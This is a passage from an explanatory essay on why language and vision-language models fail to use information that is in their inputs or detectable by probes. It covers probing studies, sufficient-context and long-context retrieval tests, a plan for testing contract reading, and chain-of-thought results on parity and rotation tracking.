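Language models can also fail to produce answers they learned in training, even when a probe can pick those answers out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studied this failure using facts that were not in the input, so its results don't measure how well models read a document or a picture. They concern only the last step, from something encoded inside the model to the answer it gives.

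The study asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. It then measured knowledge by comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The scores could come from the model's output, such as the probability it assigned to each answer or to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They could also come from a linear probe on the model's internal state after it had processed the question and a proposed answer.

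One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The model's probabilities of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so *K* was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly, so *K* was 1.

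On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The way Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe makes this last result more convincing. The correct answers in its training examples were the model's most likely outputs, and the incorrect ones came from more random sampling. If the probe had only learned to prefer likely answers, it would have given one of the lowest ranks to an answer the model never produced.

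But the probe only had to recognise a correct answer that someone had supplied, which requires less than producing it. A person can likewise recognise an author's name without being able to recall it. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples also brought only a modest gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

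### Training that the probe had and the model did not

One objection is that these comparisons are unfair to the model, because a probe trains on labelled examples of the task while the model often has only a short question to go on. Gekhman and colleagues' probe trained on about 2,000 questions, and the output-based scores used no such training. The gap might therefore reflect the extra training rather than the model's failure to use an answer it had already worked out.

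Most of Fu and colleagues' results avoid this objection, because only the depth task involved training a readout. For the other tasks, the objection to test is that the researchers chose the right comparison for the encoder. In other studies that train a probe, a fair test gives the model the same examples as the probe and includes the usual comparison with a predictor trained on those examples using only the raw input.

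Liang, Cheng and Wajid made both comparisons in *Decodable but Not Actionable* (August 2026). They gave language models engineering sketches as text that listed each shape, such as a line or circle, with its coordinates and dimensions. The models had to say which of eight relations, such as parallel, perpendicular or tangent, held between two of the shapes. They scored answers with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the eight relations equally, so guessing gives 0.125.

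Linear probes trained on large samples scored 0.683 to 0.725 across eight models. The models' own answers, without any training on the task, scored 0.028 to 0.344. Some of this gap came from bias toward particular labels. Mistral-7B, for example, answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for this bias raised the range to 0.142–0.380, still far below the probes' scores. Four worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138.

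Liang and colleagues then gave three kinds of learner the same 400 labelled pairs of shapes. They fine-tuned the language model with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights. They trained a linear probe on the states of the original model, and they trained decision trees on the shapes' numbers alone:

| Model | No training on the task | Fine-tuned model | Probe | Decision trees on the input |
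|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.089 | 0.637 | 0.611 | 0.484 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.680 | 0.627 | 0.475 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.699 | 0.624 | 0.475 |

The objection is largely right about the size of the gap. Once the models had the same training as the probes, they did slightly better than the probes. But the last column shows that the internal states were useful too, since with 400 training examples, a probe did much better than a predictor working from the raw numbers. With far more examples, the decision trees reached about 0.70, so the relations could be recovered from the input, but the pretrained model's processing made them easier to learn.

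Linear probes on the states of randomly initialised copies of the networks scored only 0.475 to 0.546 with the large samples, so most of the pretrained models' advantage over these copies came from what the pretrained models had learned.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can fix a failure that looks almost total when a model has had no training on the task. It doesn't show that the models already knew the relations and failed to report them because, as Liang and colleagues point out, fine-tuning may have changed the internal states as well as connecting them to the right words.

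The matching test for the ostrich would be to fine-tune the model on the same ordinary counting images that trained the probes, then test it on the edited pictures. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning doesn't settle the question because it used copies of the test pictures.

### When better internal information goes with better answers

Despite the failures above, internal information may still matter to performance. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) measured how well they could pick out objects in an image from the vectors that attention retrieves from it. Across models of different sizes and versions, those whose vectors made objects easier to pick out also did better on perception benchmarks. This may partly be because larger and newer models tend to be better in general.

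Their results on individual questions are more informative. For three tasks, they compared LLaVA-OneVision 7B's answer with the answer obtained by directly comparing these vectors. The model was wrong while the vectors gave the right answer in 33.3% of questions about art style, 18.5% of questions about visual similarity and 7.5% of questions about matching parts of objects. From the published percentages, we can also work out how often the model was right in each situation:

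| Task | Vectors right | Model right when vectors were right | Model right when vectors were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of objects (4 options) | 41% | 82% | 4% |
| Art style (2 options) | 81% | 59% | 32% |
| Visual similarity (2 options) | 91% | 80% | 75% |

When matching parts of objects, the model was usually right if the vectors gave the right answer and nearly always wrong if they didn't, so a decodable answer was a good predictor of a correct output. It was a much poorer predictor on art style, where the model did only slightly better than guessing even when the vectors gave the right answer. The last figure for visual similarity is based on only about 24 questions.

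The language model can also improve the visual information it receives. In the same study, the projector's output scored 36.9 on a test of matching object parts, while the best vectors inside the language model scored 46.1. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the image vectors in three models by disabling some of the attention between parts of the picture. The language models largely made up for the loss. A whole model may therefore answer correctly even when its encoder alone does poorly.

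Sometimes a model answers incorrectly because it never forms a useful representation. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and asked how many of each shape there were. The program completely determines the picture, but Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better when given the picture than when given the program. They did about as badly on the programs as similar language models never trained on images, and probes found no more visual structure in their internal states than in those of the language models.

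Singh and colleagues then trained a vision-language model to produce, from the program alone, the internal vectors it would have produced from the picture. Although the training never included the correct counts, the model became better at counting shapes from programs, including programs more complex than those it was trained on. Here, improving what the model encoded was enough to improve its answers.

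## Testing facts placed in the prompt

Text is easier to experiment with than images, because a tester can choose exactly which facts a prompt contains, where they appear and what surrounds them. The tester can also ask the model to repeat a passage word for word, which directly checks whether the model can find it. These tests don't require access to the model's internal states, so they also work on commercial models.

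### Sufficient context

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches in the prompt. When such a system answers wrongly, the retrieved documents may have lacked the necessary facts, or the model may have failed to use facts that were there. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) measures how often models fail in each situation.

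They define a context as sufficient for a question if the information in it makes some answer plausible. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. The text "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend. A tester can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer, and a document that clearly states a false answer also counts as sufficient.

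People labelled 115 question-context pairs by this definition, and Joren and colleagues looked for an automatic method to reproduce those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93.0% of the time, compared with only 80.9% for checking whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text. A city's name can appear in a passage that doesn't answer the question, and a text can establish a date without writing it in the expected form.

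They then used Gemini's labels to sort the questions in three datasets. FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time, Musique has questions that combine two to four facts, and HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia. The models answered this share of the questions correctly:

| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | Musique, sufficient | Musique, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
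|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 41.2% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 44.1% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 33.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

The three leading models of the time failed on 11% to 33% of the questions even when the context contained enough information to answer them. Gemma, a smaller open model, failed on about three quarters of such questions in two of the datasets.

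The models also failed in different ways. On the 63 human-labelled pairs with sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost equally accurate, at 84.1% and 85.7%. But Gemini answered wrongly 14.3% of the time and declined to answer 1.6% of the time, while Claude answered wrongly 3.2% of the time and declined 11.1% of the time. Some apparent errors in the larger datasets arose because the document contradicted the dataset's official answer.

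Sufficient context wasn't necessary for a correct answer either. Joren and colleagues report that leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time without it, though Claude's score on FreshQA was slightly lower, at 33.3%. A model can guess the answer to a yes/no question or remember an answer from training. GPT-4o answered 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents. The text can also supply one of two necessary facts while the model already knows the other. For one question, the context listed the actresses in a film but not the roles they had played in an older sitcom.

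Labelling errors probably explain little of this. Gemini missed 6.5% of the pairs that humans had labelled as having sufficient context. If it did equally well on a dataset split evenly between sufficient and insufficient contexts, about 6.5% of the pairs it called insufficient would actually be sufficient. That could raise accuracy on the pairs it called insufficient by at most 6.5 percentage points.

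The type of question matters much more. Joren and colleagues chose human-labelled pairs that depend on the text, and on these, models were right only 8% to 23% of the time without sufficient context.

Adding documents made models answer more often. Claude declined 84.1% of questions when it had no documents and 52% when it had some. It gave a wrong answer for 36.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as having insufficient context. A company can't assume that a model will detect when the search software has left out the relevant clause.

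### Facts in the middle of a long prompt

Moving a fact within a prompt usually doesn't change the information, so if accuracy changes, the cause is in the model. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that a fact's position had a large effect. According to McKinnon's account in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 found facts most accurately at the start and end of a long context and much less so in the middle.

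Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, used probes to test whether models had located the facts they failed to report. In one task, the prompt listed 100 pairs of random codes, and the model had to give the partner of a stated code. In the other, the prompt contained 30 documents, one of which answered a question. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the state at the last position to predict where the right pair or document was in the list.

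With the code pairs, the best layer's probe was almost always right wherever the pair was in the list, even when Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B gave the wrong code or replied that the list didn't contain it. With the documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's own answers at every position. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell".

That phrase goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the probe identified only the location of the right pair. The codes were random, so the probe could hardly have found that pair unless the model had already matched the stated code to the list. But a model that has located pair 47 still has to copy a long code from it without a mistake. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a passage and citing it are different abilities.

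They also found that models needed more layers to locate information in the middle of the prompt. The model tended to answer more accurately when the probes succeeded at an earlier layer. This doesn't prove that locating information in a later layer causes errors, since a harder position could both delay the model and make it less accurate.

By 2025, at least one model could find single facts anywhere in a very long prompt. McKinnon, who works at Google, inserted 20 invented lines of dialogue into the script of the TV series *Friends*, including one in which Joey signs up for banjo lessons. He then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, 26 questions about them. The model answered all 26 correctly at each of seven prompt lengths, from 13% to 92% of its limit of about a million tokens. McKinnon also checked that the answers weren't available without the inserted lines.

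A model with a true error rate of about 11% would still answer all 26 questions correctly about 5% of the time, so a perfect score at any one length leaves an error rate that high plausible. Pooling the seven lengths lowers the highest plausible error rate to under 2%, although they reuse the same questions. A bigger limitation is that the task was easy, since each fact was unique, nothing in the script contradicted it, and the questions used much the same words as the inserted lines.

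### Reciting a problem and solving it

A model that can find every fact it needs might be expected to do as well with a long prompt as with a short one. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by splitting short problems into evidence and a question, then inserting filler between the two. They put the evidence at the very start, where models usually find it easily, and used four tasks:

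- **Variable sums**: add three of 50 listed variables.
- **GSM8K**: grade-school maths problems.
- **MMLU**: multiple-choice exam questions.
- **HumanEval**: short programming tasks.

One study tested retrieval from context by asking the model to recite the evidence and the question, with a score of zero if even one token differed. This test used the same problems that the model had to solve. Many earlier studies tested retrieval and reasoning on different material, so a model could pass the retrieval test and still miss something it needed for the reasoning test.

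Du and colleagues extended MMLU problems to 30,000 tokens with Paul Graham essays. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Only 3% of the recitations failed, so those failures can't explain the drop.

However, the model recited and solved the problems in separate runs. Reproducing a problem when asked doesn't prove that the model retrieved it equally well while solving it.

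The essays might also have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. In one problem, *x*₁ = 100, *x*₂ = *x*₁ and *x*₃ = *x*₂ + 46, and a model had to find *x*₃. It answered 146 when the question came straight after the equations. With 25,000 spaces in between, it calculated that *x*₂ was 100, then replied that it couldn't find *x*₃ because it didn't have the value of *x*₂. With 30,000 spaces, Llama and Mistral-7B, the other open model in the study, did at least 7% worse on every task. The largest drop was 48%, for Llama on variable sums.

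Finally, they blocked attention to the filler altogether, a technique called masking. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, exactly as in the short prompt, but the two remained 30,000 positions apart. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
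| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The filler had no way to influence the answer, so distraction can't have caused the drop. Du and colleagues link it to earlier work suggesting that training leaves models better at handling some distances between tokens than others.

The distance between the evidence and the question doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though. When the spaces came before the evidence, so that the question followed it directly, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. In that version, the models could attend to the spaces. Long prompts may therefore hurt accuracy in at least two ways, by separating related tokens and by adding tokens that compete for attention.

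Larger commercial models did much better with spaces. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any task, and both it and Gemini 2.0 added up variables perfectly at every length. Gemini did better on GSM8K with spaces than without. The results for Claude are less reliable, since the published table gives identical figures for two tasks. The table also shows Claude losing 67.6 points on MMLU but only 6.0 on GSM8K, which might reflect a problem with the format of its answers.

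### Why reciting first helps

Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy, in which the model first recites the relevant evidence and the software then puts the recitation and the question into a new, short prompt. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on GSM8K problems surrounded by 26,250 tokens of essays.

Reciting the evidence adds no information about the answer, but it puts the evidence and the question close together without the filler, and the model was already good at problems in that form. This explains only part of the gain, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler.

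For GPT-4o, which had less to gain, the method added at most 4 points on two sets of questions from RULER, a long-context test. The method can also make answers worse, because if the model leaves an amendment out of its recitation, the new prompt no longer contains it and the model can't recover it in the second step.

### Distracting text

Unlike spaces and essays, the extra text in real prompts often resembles the problem the model has to solve. For example, a company may paste in twenty supply contracts and ask about one of them.

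Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a GSM8K problem at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, the same kind of problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. They tested nine models, including four that were new in spring 2026. These are the results at 64,000 tokens for the four new models and one older one, MiMo-v2-Flash:

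| Model | Worked solutions, problem at end | Worked solutions, problem in middle | Unanswered questions, problem at end | Unanswered questions, problem in middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 84% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 82% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 50% |

When the filler was worked solutions, three of the four new models stayed within 6 points of their accuracy at the end. When it was unanswered questions, all four scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle at every length. Each condition had only 50 problems, so two problems make a difference of 4 points, and the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 14 points either way. This margin is too wide to rank the models closely, but a fall from 96% to 8% is far too large for it to explain.

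Putting a problem in the middle of the prompt did little harm by itself. With unrelated prose as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 98% of the problems when they came at the end of 64,000 tokens and 100% when they came in the middle. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model, was an exception and lost about 30 points. Longer prompts weren't always worse. With unanswered questions as filler, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens but only 18 at 64,000.

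The wrong answers suggest that the models often answered a filler problem instead of the target problem. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a filler problem. At the end position, 22% did, probably mostly by coincidence, because many of these problems have small whole-number answers. With worked solutions at 8,000 tokens, all of Qwen's wrong answers in the middle position matched the last filler problem, whose solution came at the end of the prompt.

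A model that answers the wrong problem may have no difficulty with the facts in the right one. Zhang and colleagues found support for this when they left the problem in the middle of an 8,000-token prompt and added a copy at the end. All nine models came within 4 points of their usual accuracy on problems placed at the end. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate an effect of position from confusion among similar questions. The distinction matters because clearer instructions about which question to answer might fix confusion but not a general weakness with material in the middle of a prompt.

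### Wording that doesn't match

The inserted *Friends* dialogue and McKinnon's questions shared words, so the model could find each answer by looking for those words. NoLiMa, a test from 2025, removes this help. According to *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025), its questions are about a fact hidden in a long text and use words that the fact doesn't contain. One question is which character has been to Helsinki. The text might mention only that someone lives beside the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

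Pal and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned at length before answering. Its accuracy was 94.66% with 250 tokens of text, 55.76% with 16,000 and 45.56% with 32,000. The high score on short texts shows the model nearly always had the outside knowledge it needed. As the texts got longer, it became less able to find or recognise the relevant sentence among many others.

Pal and colleagues raised accuracy at 32,000 tokens to 52.39% by defining the relevant categories in the prompt and marking passages that belonged to them. They took the categories from the keywords that the test's designers had used to write the hidden facts. A user who doesn't yet know what the text contains could rarely give such precise hints.

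Contracts have the same difficulty. A question about the "notice period to stop renewal" shares almost no words with a clause that reads "either party may elect not to extend the term by writing to the other sixty days before expiry".

### Facts that contradict what the model learned

A prompt can also contradict what a model learned in training, and the model may then give the answer it learned, much as vision-language models said a three-legged ostrich had two legs. Researchers can test for this by replacing a name in a document with a wrong one and checking which name the model gives. Joren and colleagues attribute this method to a 2024 study by Jian Xie and others.

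Facts that have changed since training allow a more natural test. In 2026 experiments by Walters and colleagues, putting an up-to-date page in the prompt stopped gemma-4-31b from endorsing any outdated claims about athletes, but the smaller qwen3-8b still endorsed some.

Before running such a test, the tester has to decide whether the document or the outside world determines the right answer. For a contract, the document does. If clause 14 specifies forty-five days, that is the correct answer, however unusual. For a question about who currently holds a record, an old newspaper article in the prompt may be outdated, so a model that repeats it faithfully can still misinform the user.

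### Long-context scores in 2026

Leading models now find single facts in long prompts almost every time. In mid-2026, the software vendor CodingFleet reported that GPT-5.5 found a single fact hidden in a million tokens 96% of the time, and Gemini 3 did so 99% of the time.

Their scores are much lower when the prompt contains several similar passages. The usual test of this is MRCR, which *TrajLong* (2026) describes as a long conversation with repeated, similar requests. The model has to reproduce one particular response, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives these scores for the version with eight similar responses:

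- Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens.
- GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million.
- Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% at a million.

A few months later, CodingFleet reported 74.0% for GPT-5.5 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's score had doubled within one release, while Anthropic's had fallen by more than half, so a newer model doesn't necessarily use long prompts better than the one it replaces.

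Small differences between such scores mean little, since the tests are not always the same. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had used different versions of both MRCR and the single-fact test, and that Google had used a version of MRCR that outside researchers couldn't obtain.

MRCR still only requires a model to find and repeat text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, October 2026) tested two harder ways of using a long prompt. In state tracking, the prompt gives a starting position and a long series of changes, and the model has to work out the result. One task is to follow balls hidden under cups as someone swaps the cups. In pattern learning, the prompt gives many examples of someone's behaviour, such as a chess player's past games, and the model has to predict what that person will do next.

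They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on prompts of 512,000 tokens, with 50 examples per task. All five were close to perfect at recall. But on the cups and two similar tasks with coins and market orders, the models often did no better than a simple baseline such as guessing, and sometimes did worse.

The starting position and the swaps determine where each ball ends up, and a patient person could follow them easily. But small error rates add up, so a model that handles each swap correctly 99.9% of the time would get through 1,000 swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

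Yen and colleagues also told the models not to solve these tasks with code, although a short program could track the cups perfectly, and limited the length of the models' reasoning. Some reasoning models reached that limit before giving an answer. An AI agent that can run programs might therefore do far better, and so might newer models from the same developers.

The pattern-learning results differ more from what the information in the prompt would suggest. Each additional game gives more evidence about how a player chooses moves, so the best possible prediction can only improve. Performance sometimes rose at moderate lengths but declined at long ones. Chroma's *Context Rot* found a similar decline in 18 earlier models, including on tasks as simple as copying repeated words. Chroma sells software that selects documents for prompts, so it has an interest in concluding that shorter prompts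 are better, but Du and colleagues' results support the same conclusion.

### A test plan for supplied facts

Suppose the company wants to use a model to read notice periods in contracts of up to 64,000 tokens. It first needs to confirm that its software passes the whole contract to the model and that tokenisation hasn't hidden anything the question depends on. It can then proceed in three steps.

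1. **Short-input baseline.** Give the model only the question, clause 14 and any amendment to it. If the model fails here, the length of the contract isn't the problem. Asking the same question with no contract text at all shows how often the model would be right by guessing.
2. **Recitation.** Give the model the whole contract and ask it to copy out the passages that set the notice period. Do this in a separate run, because reciting first can improve the answer. If the model copies the right passages but then answers wrongly in the ordinary run, a new prompt built from the recitation may help. If it copies the wrong ones, better search is more promising.
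3. **Variations.** Start from a long prompt that the model handles well, then change one feature at a time and keep the rest fixed.

| Feature | Starting version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Clause 14 near the end of the prompt | Clause 14 in the middle |
| Length | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Filler | Unrelated prose | Other supply contracts with their own notice periods |
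| Wording | The question uses the clause's own terms | The question uses everyday terms |

When the filler includes other contracts, the question has to say which contract it is about. Otherwise, a wrong answer may only show that the question was ambiguous. Some of the notice periods should also be unusual, so that a model is unlikely to get them right by guessing.

Every version should use the same contracts, so that differences in their difficulty cancel out. If a model is right about 90% of the time, its score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 50 contracts and 1.5 with 400.

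Changing one feature at a time shows which feature caused a drop, but it can miss failures that occur only when several features are combined. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 98% with the problem at the end of unrelated prose, 100% with the problem moved to the middle, and 96% with the problem still at the end but the filler changed to worked solutions. With both changes at once, it scored 8%, a failure that testing each change separately would have missed. The company should therefore also test the hardest combination its users are likely to produce, such as a question in everyday terms about a clause in the middle of 64,000 tokens of similar contracts.

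## When available information does become competence

The argument that a model will be able to do a task because its input contains the necessary information is sometimes right. Models that used to miss facts in the middle of long prompts now find single facts almost every time, and fine-tuning on a few hundred examples has fixed failures that looked almost total. In both cases, the inputs already contained the answers when the models were failing. The argument can predict such successes, but only with premises beyond the information being present.

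### The best case for the argument

If the input determines the answer, Fano's inequality sets no minimum error rate. Any remaining errors then come from the model or its training, both of which developers can change. This assumes that someone has checked the input the model actually receives.

If a person can get the answer from the same input, there is more reason to expect that a model can too. The person's success shows that the answer can be computed from the input in a reasonable time, which rules out cases like the encrypted contract. But people also use knowledge that isn't in the input, so the model needs to have learned something equivalent in training.

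The model must also be able to carry out such a computation. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, note that a large enough network can compute any yes/no function of a fixed number of bits, although the obvious construction grows exponentially with the number of bits. A theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal, cited in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), states that if a problem can be solved in *t* steps of ordinary computation, some transformer can solve it by writing out at most *t* steps of reasoning. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the weights for such a transformer.

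The last premise is that training finds parameters that use the information. The excess loss has two parts, one from the limits of the model family and one from imperfect training, and both can shrink as models and data grow. If both approach zero, the loss approaches its floor and the model becomes reliable on the kinds of input it was trained on. This assumes that using the information lowers the loss, that gradient descent doesn't get stuck, and that the training data cover the conditions of use. Even when the average loss is close to its floor, the model can still fail on rare cases.

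Even when all these premises hold, they don't determine how much data success will take. If the excess loss falls in proportion to *N*^−0.1, where *N* is the number of training examples, halving it takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data. With an exponent of −0.5, it takes only four times as much.

### Parity with intermediate results

Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, is one of the main ways models have come to use information they previously couldn't. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next pass. A model that writes 100 tokens before answering therefore runs 100 passes, and each can build on earlier results.

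Parity splits easily into such steps. We can find whether 10110100 has an odd number of ones by comparing the bits in pairs, writing 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Repeating this gives 1010, then 11, then 0, so the number of ones is even. Each step uses only two earlier values.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki used this method on the harder problem in which the model doesn't know which bits matter. If 32 of 64 bits matter, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. By the earlier bound for hidden parities, the gradient typically differs between subsets by no more than about *G*/1.4 billion. But if training also supplies the correct result of the first step, the model only has to find which two of the 64 bits produced it. There are 2,016 possible pairs, so the same bound allows a difference of *G*/45.

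Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single, carefully chosen gradient step if it is trained on all the intermediate results and receives the correct earlier results at each step. They then trained four versions on 100,000 examples with more ordinary settings:

| Version | What training scored | Result with 32 relevant bits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Only the final answer | No progress |
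| Plain chain | Every step, with the model building on its own earlier results | Better at some steps, but no progress on the final answer |
| Chain with correct earlier results supplied | Every step | Learned the task |
| Chain with a consistency check | Every step, blocking later steps until earlier ones worked | Learned the task |

The direct version also ran 31 passes before answering, so extra computation alone wasn't enough. The plain chain failed because errors in early steps spoiled later ones. The successful versions had help during training that the input didn't provide, since the intermediate results reveal which bits belong to the hidden subset. At test time, they received only the 64 bits.

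Training doesn't always have to score each step separately. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained transformers on the parity of 50 bits, using a mixture of bare answers and worked examples. When worked examples were scarce, next-token prediction alone produced models that failed on new inputs. Models did better with further training that rewarded only correct final answers, though the first stage had already shown them some correct working.

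Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, give another reason why a chain of thought helps. They derived an upper limit on a transformer's error on new inputs, assuming that training finds a solution at least as simple and stable as one they constructed by hand. For parity, this limit grows linearly with input length when the model uses a chain of thought and exponentially when it doesn't. The actual error can be far below the limit, so the result supports using a chain of thought but doesn't prove that models without one must do badly.

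### A computation too deep for one pass

Chain of thought helps today's language models with parity mainly by making parity easier to learn. People often say that a chain helps because some problems are too deep for a single pass, but these models have dozens of layers, more than parity requires. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that two layers are enough, and they constructed a four-layer version that avoids several unrealistic assumptions of earlier designs. One layer isn't enough, because flipping any of *n* bits always changes the parity, whereas for a function that one layer can compute, the average number of bits whose flipping changes the answer grows only slightly faster than √*n*.

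Tracking an object through a series of rotations is a better example. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) uses a set of 60 rotations called *A*₅, in which any two rotations in a row are equivalent to a single rotation in the set. The model reads a list of *n* rotations and has to name the one equivalent to them all. The order matters, so the model can't solve the task by counting how often each rotation occurs. Theory predicts that for long enough lists, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do better in one pass than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60 (about 1.7%).

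With a chain, the model can write the combined rotation after each item, so it needs to combine only two rotations at a time. Small transformers trained this way got every test list right, up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template before the model answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, even though the rotations were still in the input.

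They also trained models without a chain but gave them the correct combined rotation at every position during training, so a weak training signal is an unlikely explanation for the failures. The number of rotations that the models could track depended on how many layers they had:

| Layers | Rotations tracked correctly in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

Depth doesn't explain every failure in the study. Models trained to write only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. A four-layer model that can track about 30 rotations in one pass should be able to combine two, so the more likely cause is that the model didn't learn the method in training. Another set of 60 operations can in theory be combined in a single pass at any length, but models without a chain got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128.

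The same caution applies to larger models. He and colleagues described the rotation task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. With its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without the chain, it was right at most 3% of the time, but it did just as badly on two sets of operations that don't require depth. The model may depend on written working even where a single pass could be enough. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, erasing its chain lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points. Nobody knows how much of that drop comes from a limit on what one pass can compute.

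Chain of thought strengthens the argument from presence. If a person can solve a problem in small steps from the same input, and the model can write as many steps as it needs, the network's depth is no longer a reason to expect failure. The model still has to learn the steps and carry them out correctly.

### Sex from retinal photographs

Doctors have examined living retinas since the 1850s without noticing that men's and women's differ. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks could predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97. Given one random man and one random woman, they score the man's photograph as more likely to be male 97% of the time.

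Asking a person to answer from the same input would have given the wrong forecast here, because eye specialists didn't know what to look for. But the model was trained on photographs labelled with each patient's recorded sex, so the loss directly rewarded any pattern that predicted it, and there were enough patients for a faint pattern to stand out.

Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning*, trained a model to predict sex using 84,743 retinal photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study. The model was right 86.5% of the time on other UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% of the time on 252 from an eye hospital. In the hospital set, its accuracy was 85.4% on healthy eyes and 69.4% on eyes with disease at the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central vision. This difference suggests that the model relies partly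 on the fovea. It also means that the model's competence has to be stated for a particular range of patients, even though the photographs do contain information about sex.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

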